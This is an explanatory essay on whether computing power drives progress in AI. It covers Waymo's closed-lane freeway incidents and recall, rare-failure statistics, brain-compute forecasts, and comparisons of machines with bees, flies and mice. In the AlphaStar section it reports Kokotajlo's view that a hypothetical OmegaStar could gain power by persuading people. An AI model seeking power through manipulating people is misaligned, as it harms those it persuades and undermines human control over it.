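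*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, despite the correction, Waymo counted 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 9. In one case, three cars entered the same closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. Another car tried to get past highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present.

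Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other cities. It said that the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. At the end of November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, keeping them off freeways as an interim remedy. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

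If the fleet was still driving about 4 million miles a week, 11 incidents in 40 days is about one for every two million miles on all roads. Waymo's injury crashes on city streets were slightly more common than that. A regulator can reasonably accept that crash rate but not the incidents, because a taxi travelling at freeway speed among road workers could kill several people. But crash statistics don't count incidents in which the car happened to miss everyone.

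Unlike most human mistakes, software failures also repeat from one car to the next. One inattentive driver may enter a closed lane, but the drivers behind will probably notice the cones. Waymo's cars all run similar software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same.

### Why a smooth average can hide this

A model's average error weights its error in each kind of situation by how often that situation occurs. In a made-up example, closed lanes make up one mile in 10,000, and a model's error is 10 there and 1 everywhere else.

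average error = 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10 = 1.0009

If more computation reduces the ordinary error by 20 percent but does not improve handling of closed lanes, the average error falls by almost exactly 20 percent. If engineers instead solve closed lanes completely and change nothing else, the average falls by 0.1 percent. The scaling curve would show a large improvement in the first case and almost none in the second, although only the second car would be ready for freeways.

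Training has the same bias, since it adjusts a model mainly to reduce the errors that contribute most to the average. Developers can compensate by showing the model rare situations more often. Baniodeh and colleagues included construction zones and road closures in their selection of varied recordings. Showing rare situations more often helps only with those that someone has already recorded or thought of.

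### How many miles it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a car makes a certain dangerous mistake once in ten million miles on average, and that the mistakes occur independently. The chance of seeing it at least once is:

chance = 1 − e^(−miles ÷ 10,000,000)

After ten million miles the chance is only 63 percent. Raising it to 95 percent takes 10,000,000 × ln(20), or about 30 million miles, because the exponential term must fall to 0.05. The table gives the distance for several goals and the time a fleet would need at 4 million miles a week.

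| Goal | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An even chance of seeing the mistake once | 6.9 million | 12 days |
| A 95% chance of seeing it once | 30 million | 7.5 weeks |
| An average of 100 examples to learn from | 1 billion | 4.8 years |
| 95% confidence that a correction has made it ten times rarer | 300 million without the mistake | 1.4 years |

The 5.6 million miles in Waymo's scaling study would probably contain no mistake or hazard this rare. A company testing 50 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 12 years for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. A large fleet finds such problems in weeks, but on public roads, and checking a fix by driving takes much longer than finding the problem.

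The times are also optimistic, because the count of miles may have to restart with a new version of the software, and miles driven on quiet streets are little evidence of how a car will handle freeway closures. Companies therefore also stage rare situations on closed courses and in simulators. Extra computation can help in the simulators if the simulated closures are realistic enough.

### How much of the result comes from scale?

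Waymo's crash record comes from a whole system, and the company has not published a test of its cars with parts of that system removed. Outsiders therefore can't measure how much each part contributed, as researchers did for image recognition. The last column below contains rough judgements.

| Part of the system | What it does | Does it depend on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Large "teacher" models | Train the smaller models that run in the car | Yes |
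| A vision-language model | Interprets unusual scenes | Yes |
| Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers | Supply overlapping views of the surroundings | No |
| Detailed maps | Describe the road | Partly |
| A separate checking system | Examines every path the main model proposes | Partly |
| Remote assistance | Lets the car ask a person about a confusing situation | No |
| Release criteria and limits on where cars drive | Keep the cars out of conditions Waymo considers unready | No |

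Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that small models perform better when large models are trained first and what they have learned is transferred to the small ones. Waymo's vision-language model was trained using Google's Gemini, according to the company's description quoted in *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, so the cars also benefit from computation that Google used for other purposes. The same description lists high-definition maps, which once looked like an alternative to learning, among the things Waymo's model now produces.

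Waymo (2026) also describes the checking system as based on AI, so "hand-built" isn't quite accurate. People decided that the system should exist and be independent of the main model, a choice Waymo calls "non-negotiable". Waymo also credits remote assistance with part of its ability to expand safely. Before each major change, it applies the twelve acceptance criteria from its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

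Scale probably explains much of the cars' skill in ordinary traffic, where the scaling study found steady gains. But Waymo never tried relying on scale alone, so its record doesn't show that scale would have been enough. When the cars kept entering closed lanes, the immediate fix was a rule that kept them away.

### The case for relying on scale

Some of Waymo's competitors use a single end-to-end network that turns sensor readings directly into driving commands. They can argue that every hand-designed stage discards information. For example, a list of positions and speeds may leave out a worker's gesture or a driver's glance. Waymo's researchers suspect that their simplified description of the scene contributed to the error that more computation didn't remove, and they ask whether an end-to-end design would learn more from the same data. A system that needs fewer sensors and no detailed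 maps would also be cheaper to take to new cities.

Some evidence supports this approach. Baniodeh and colleagues describe a 2024 study of end-to-end models trained on up to 30,000 hours of driving, in which performance improved as a power law in the amount of data, in closed-loop as well as open-loop tests. Adding more rare situations helped considerably. *GAIA-1* (2023) reports that the developers of a model that generates driving video could predict its final performance from runs that used less than a twentieth of the computation. Both results concern average performance, so they don't resolve the problem of rare failures.

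In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, replied that even models with trillions of parameters make things up, and that a car can't refresh the page and try again. Waymo would benefit commercially if there were no shortcut, since it has spent more than 15 years on the longer route. Its safeguards also failed to keep its cars out of closed lanes, which is a reason to improve them but doesn't show that a single network would have recognised the closures.

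A comparison of driverless crash rates would be better evidence than either argument. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because the other companies had to report their crashes but not their mileage.

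## Do machines with an animal's computing power match the animal?

If the threshold version of the computation claim is right, a machine with about the computing power of an animal's brain should do about what the animal does. This can be tested on perception and steering because anatomists can count the neurons animals use for them. Moravec's lizard-like robots failed a test of this kind, but that result depended on his estimate of the brain's computing power, which he scaled up from the retina. Later researchers estimated it in other ways and compared machines with bees, flies and mice.

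### How much computing power does a brain have?

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any mental task a person can. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods. One scales up from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, as Moravec did. Another uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit, and a third starts from how much information neurons can send one another. Carlsmith gave most weight to the remaining method, which counts the arithmetic needed to model the signals between neurons:

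FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals a second. If modelling a signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, modelling them all takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires adds a similar amount.

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 10^21. A single H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, so if his best guess is right, the hardware already exists. But he was assuming the right software, which he warned "may be very hard to create". In machine learning, creating it means training, which takes far more computation than running the trained model. One of his examples is an image network that uses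 about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

### From brains to a forecast

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report tried to fill this gap. It forecast when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used Carlsmith's work to estimate how large such a model would be, then scaling laws to estimate how many examples it would need. The least certain part was the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model improved it. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* lists Cotra's six estimates and the weight she put on each.

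| Anchor | What training is assumed to require | Middle estimate, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with feedback after years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
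| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that all six estimates were too low. Combined with forecasts of prices, spending and better methods, the estimates gave a median date of about 2050.

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with actual training runs. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. Cotra raised the estimate to 10^28, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than natural ones. AlphaStar's training compute came within a factor of ten of the lower figure, and Grok 4's was about 500 times that figure. Neither system has the full abilities of a 32-year-old, so the amount of computation a brain does in 32 years is evidently not enough with the methods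 and data developers have used.

The forecast as a whole now looks too late, mainly because Cotra underestimated progress in methods, the part she said she had researched least. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, she expected better methods to make computation about 1.3 times as productive each year, and the actual figure was about 3. She had relied mostly on Hernandez and Brown's study of how much computation newer networks needed to match AlexNet, which is an easy target. When another forecaster put measured growth rates into a later version of the model, the date moved to about 2030. The anchors remain untested, since nobody can check how much computation a transformative model needs until one exists.

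### A bee in a maze

To support her approach, Cotra had argued that vision models were about as capable as bees and used about as much computation. Eleni Shor, an intern at the funder Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith and Cotra worked, examined this argument more closely. She looked for a task that researchers had given to both bees and machines, and chose few-shot image classification, sorting pictures into categories after seeing very few examples of each.

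The bees were trained in a 2004 experiment by Zhang, Srinivasan, Zhu and Wong. A bee entered a maze and saw a sample picture on the first wall. It then flew through a hole into a second chamber, where it could see four more pictures at the back of a third chamber. Each picture had a tube beside it, and only the tube beside the matching picture led to sugar water. Over three days each bee made about 80 rewarded visits and learned to choose the picture identical to the sample.

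The experimenters then changed the task so that none of the four pictures was identical to the sample, but one belonged to the same category, such as landscapes or star-shaped flowers. The bees chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They had done no better with identical pictures, which suggests that poor eyesight limited them more than difficulty with categories. Shor estimated that bees saw each picture at a resolution of about 20 × 20 pixels.

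For the machine, she chose a 2019 network by Lee and colleagues because it was the least accurate on a public list and therefore closest to the bees. To estimate its computation, she started from the known cost of a similar network and scaled it down for fewer layers and smaller pictures. For the bee, she applied Carlsmith's method to a brain with a million neurons and a billion synapses:

signals between neurons: 10^9 synapses × 0.3 per second × 10 FLOP = 3 × 10^9 FLOP/s

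deciding when to fire: 10^6 neurons × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^10 FLOP/s

About a third of a bee's neurons are in the mushroom bodies, the brain's main centres for learning. A third of the brain's total computing power is roughly 4 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Shor guessed that a bee took five seconds to choose, which gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP per choice.

| | Bee | Image network |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 4 | 5 |
| Accuracy | About 60%, equivalent to roughly 55% with five choices | 72.8% |
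| Picture size in pixels | About 20 × 20 | 32 × 32 |
| FLOP per choice | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^7 |

On these figures, the network did at least as well with a thousandth of the computation. If the same ratio held for people, a transformative model would need a thousandth of a human brain's computing power, and Cotra's middle date would move from about 2050 to 2035. Shor recommended moving it only to 2045 because she was very uncertain about her result.

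She also thought the comparison favoured the machine, mainly because the network only classifies pictures, while a bee's brain does much more. How much this matters is a guess. Carlsmith had considered that classifying images might occupy between 0.3 and 10 percent of the human visual cortex. If the same share applied to the mushroom bodies, the gap would shrink from 1,000-fold to between 3-fold and 100-fold. The biological figures are also uncertain by a factor of about a hundred in either direction.

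Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought Shor's thousandfold gap should be about fifty times smaller. A bee also uses its eyesight to detect movement and judge distance, and it can probably recognise things in a wider range of pictures. It may also know the right answer but fly elsewhere because it wants something else, so the 60 percent figure could understate what it recognises. These are sensible reasons to shrink the gap, but no measurement supports the factor of fifty. Shah's "wild" guess was that a transformative model would need about 20 times less computing power than a human brain.

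A similar estimate based on the human visual cortex, *estimating brain equivalent compute from image recognition*, was also well below Cotra's figures. The visual cortex does far more than recognise still pictures, which the author realised only after collecting most of the data.

One way to handle this problem is to treat the brain as an upper limit. *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) divides Carlsmith's range by about 10 FLOP per parameter, then doubles the result because developers would usually train a larger model for less time. By this estimate, a model with 2 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^16 parameters should match anything a person's brain does in one second. Most tasks should need far fewer parameters, since they use only part of the brain. A small network that classifies pictures well is consistent with this limit, but it can't show how much computation the whole animal needs.

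The bees still had the clear advantage of learning from less training. Lee and colleagues' network had practised on a great many similar classification problems, while the bees had practised only matching identical pictures and went on to match categories without being taught to. Bees may have needed less training because evolution had already equipped them to see flowers and landscapes. Shor couldn't tell whether the bees were better learners or had inherited this advantage, because researchers can't remove what an animal inherits in the way they can control what a network has seen.

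Bees also look at pictures differently from image networks. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* simulates a bee that flies past a pattern and samples five overlapping patches in turn. The patches pass from 5,625 light sensors through two layers of neurons to 50 neurons, which come to respond to edges moving at particular angles. Exposure to natural scenes first shaped the visual part of the network, much as evolution and early experience might. Twenty simulated bees then practised telling a plus sign from a multiplication sign, with 100 exposures to each. The model suggests that a bee's movements help it see, a contribution that Shor's estimate leaves out.

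### AlphaStar as an insect

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, made a similar comparison for control. AlphaStar has about a tenth as many parameters as a honeybee has synapses, yet it beat nearly all human players at StarCraft II. People could sometimes trick it into repeating a stupid mistake, but Kokotajlo pointed out that insects can be tricked this way too.

The comparison between AlphaStar and an animal has the same weakness as the one with image networks. AlphaStar only had to play StarCraft, and it received a list of units, so it did not have to recognise them. A parameter is also only loosely comparable to a synapse.

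Kokotajlo then asked what developers could have built if computers had suddenly become a trillion times faster in 2016, with a matching increase in memory. DeepMind could have used about 10^35 FLOP instead of 10^23. One of the five designs he imagined, OmegaStar, is a version of AlphaStar ten million times larger, with roughly as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. It would practise all 30,000 or so games in an online shop as thoroughly as AlphaStar practised StarCraft, using about 10^34 FLOP. Developers could use the remaining computation to train it on text and video and let it talk to people.

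Kokotajlo first gave a 90 percent chance, and later 80 percent, that 10^35 FLOP would be enough for transformative AI with the ideas of 2020. Cotra's forecast implied about 50 percent. They disagree about whether a specific amount of computation, stated in advance, would be sufficient. Kokotajlo didn't expect anyone to reach 10^35 FLOP soon, but he argued that people who think it would be enough should also give more weight to much smaller amounts being enough.

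One critic objected that the designs described what would go into the machine but left readers to imagine the results. Kokotajlo agreed that he could have argued for the results in more detail, for example by pointing out that AlphaStar was superhuman. But AlphaStar ranked below the best players, so it doesn't show that a larger version would be superhuman at every game.

Another critic thought the budget was too small, because a game of StarCraft takes thousands of actions, while a large real-world project might take billions and give the system much more to see and interpret. Kokotajlo expected skills from many short games to carry over to longer plans. He also thought OmegaStar wouldn't need to control robots, because it could gain power by persuading people. If so, OmegaStar could succeed without matching an animal at moving through the world.

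Three reviewers saw no reason why a method working with a trillion times more computation should make anyone more confident that a million times more would be enough. Kokotajlo replied that it would be odd to think a trillion times more was very probably enough while giving a million times more almost no chance. His reply is stronger for someone with no firm view of what the smaller budget could achieve than for someone with specific reasons to think it would fail.

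The largest models of 2026 used roughly a ten-millionth of the computation OmegaStar would need, so nobody has come close to trying it. Even though it would play many games, they would also be easy tests of the computation claim.

### Worms and flies

Small nervous systems allow a more direct test, because computation for them is cheap. Another of Kokotajlo's designs would simulate a brain-like network and let artificial evolution adjust whatever biologists don't know about it. Shah asked why nobody had already done this convincingly for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take:

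302 neurons × 86,400 seconds × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s × 10,000 worms ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP

He put the cost at about $3. Kokotajlo answered that a worm might be unusually hard to simulate for its size, because its genes could specify each of its 302 neurons separately. A human genome is far too small to do this for every neuron in a human brain. Even if worm neurons were a thousand times harder to simulate, the simulation would cost only $3,000. He also mentioned a 2005 study that had produced some wormlike behaviour by this kind of search, but neither he nor Shah had examined the research closely.

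Fruit flies now provide better evidence, since researchers have mapped the wiring of the whole nervous system in one female and one male. *The cyborg fly* (Muñoz Arias, 2026) ran both maps, each with about 160,000 neurons, inside simulated bodies. Shor's figures for each neuron and synapse put a fly's nervous system at about 2 × 10^9 FLOP/s. An RTX 4090 graphics card could supply about 40,000 times that.

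The wiring alone produced several reflexes. Both simulated flies extended their mouthparts towards sugar, and their leg muscles resisted when something pushed a joint. The male also signalled a take-off when a dark disc loomed on one side. But neither fly could hold its body up or walk on six legs, and in free flight they tipped over within about a quarter of a second. Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers to get walking and stable flight, and the simulated nervous system could then steer those controllers.

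More computing power would not have fixed this directly. A wiring map shows how many synapses connect two neurons but not how strong the synapses are, and it omits most electrical connections and the chemicals that change how neurons respond. The simulated bodies may also be inaccurate in ways that affect balance.

Training can supply some of what the wiring map leaves out. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes a simulated fly whose artificial network learned to reproduce the walking and flight of real flies, including sharp turns. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) combines training with the map by using the fly's wiring as the layout of a controller. So computation can make up for missing biological knowledge, at least for particular movements and when developers have recordings or rewards to train with.

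Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) made a stronger claim for untrained wiring in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Their simulated fly reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources. When they rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached only 18 percent. They concluded that navigation needed the real wiring.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt this experiment and found that the navigation came from a rule in the software connecting the network to the body. The rule slowed the legs on the side with more odour, and the network controlled only the strength of the slowing, through a single number.

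| Rebuilt fly | Odour sources reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Real wiring, rule on | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring, rule on | 6.2 |
| Real wiring, rule off | 1.9 |
| Random walk | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, number fixed by hand | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring, number fixed by hand | 22.9 |

The rebuilt fly scored lower than the original, and Muñoz Arias had to guess some details, so the two versions may differ in important ways. Still, the real wiring gave no clear advantage once the number was fixed. Anyone comparing a machine with an animal therefore has to check how much of the behaviour comes from the connecting software.

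### Mice and the choice of task

*Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight mice with a reinforcement learning program. The mice crossed an arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot chased them and punished them with puffs of air. The program did the same task in a simulated copy of the arena. The mice succeeded 86 percent of the time and the program about 80 percent.

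The mice and the program were nearly equal in success but behaved very differently. The mice visited 77 percent of the arena, kept close to the walls and often waited near the entrance. The program visited 21 percent and ran almost straight for the goal. A mouse avoided the robot after a single puff of air, while the program usually needed several. Han and colleagues attribute this to a fear of predators that mice evolved over millions of years.

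The program may also have been bold because its reward function subtracted as much for a puff of air as it added for reaching the water. When Han and colleagues made bad experiences count 200 times as much and penalised uncertain actions, the overlap between the places the program and the mice visited rose from 21 to 86 percent. These changes made the program behave much more like a mouse without a brain-sized network.

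A larger network can look worse on a narrow task. In a 2025 competition called Mouse vs. AI, programs had to find a target in a simulated landscape, sometimes through fog or in unfamiliar light. Pham, Dao and colleagues won with a network of about 1.4 million parameters that scored 95.4 percent (*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, 2026). Their 24-layer network scored 66 percent because it did much worse when the view changed. But on the competition's other task, predicting the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, their best network had 17.8 million parameters. One could therefore cite the competition as evidence for or against the claim that mouse-like vision needs little computation.

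### The embodied Turing test

Comparing a machine with a whole animal would avoid the problem of choosing one convenient task. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) proposed an "embodied Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. An artificial animal, either robotic or simulated, passes if its behaviour can't be told apart from the real animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Zador and colleagues suggested starting with worms and flies, then moving on to fish, rodents and primates. They wrote that no AI system was close to passing.

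They argued that most of the work in reaching human-level intelligence is matching animals, because abstract thought is recent and depends on much older skills. AI systems have since become good at difficult mathematics without first matching a mouse, so the order they recommend isn't the only possible one. The test also requires behavior that a useful machine may not need. Han and colleagues' program would fail it despite succeeding almost as often as the mice, and a delivery robot has no reason to stay close to walls as mice do.

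No robot has the range of abilities that a mouse or an insect has, but computing power probably isn't the reason. Carlsmith's best guess is that matching the human brain takes about 10^15 FLOP/s. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person, so scaling by neuron count gives about 10^12 FLOP/s for a mouse brain. A robot much larger than a mouse can carry a computer that fast. Insects are a partial exception, because a robot the size of a bee could not lift or power a graphics card.

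Nobody has built a robot mouse, perhaps partly because few people have tried. Companies want robots that fold laundry or deliver packages, and there is little money in one that forages, builds nests and hides from predators. The lack of a robot mouse is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that computation limits machine learning progress.

The other likely explanation is that developers lack what evolution gave the mouse. Zador and colleagues emphasise that animals are born with most of the skills they need or can learn them quickly, whereas most machines start with far less. This counts against the simple form of the threshold version. A defender can reply that evolution was also an enormous computation, and that enough training would recover the same skills. But Cotra estimates that evolution took 10^41 FLOP, almost 100 trillion times as much as the largest models of 2026 used,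 so nobody can test that reply by repeating evolution.

In a smaller test, developers could train controllers for one simulated fly with increasing amounts of computation, while keeping its body, senses, rewards and recordings fixed. They could then count how many of a real fly's known behaviours each controller reproduced. None of the fly or mouse studies above did this.
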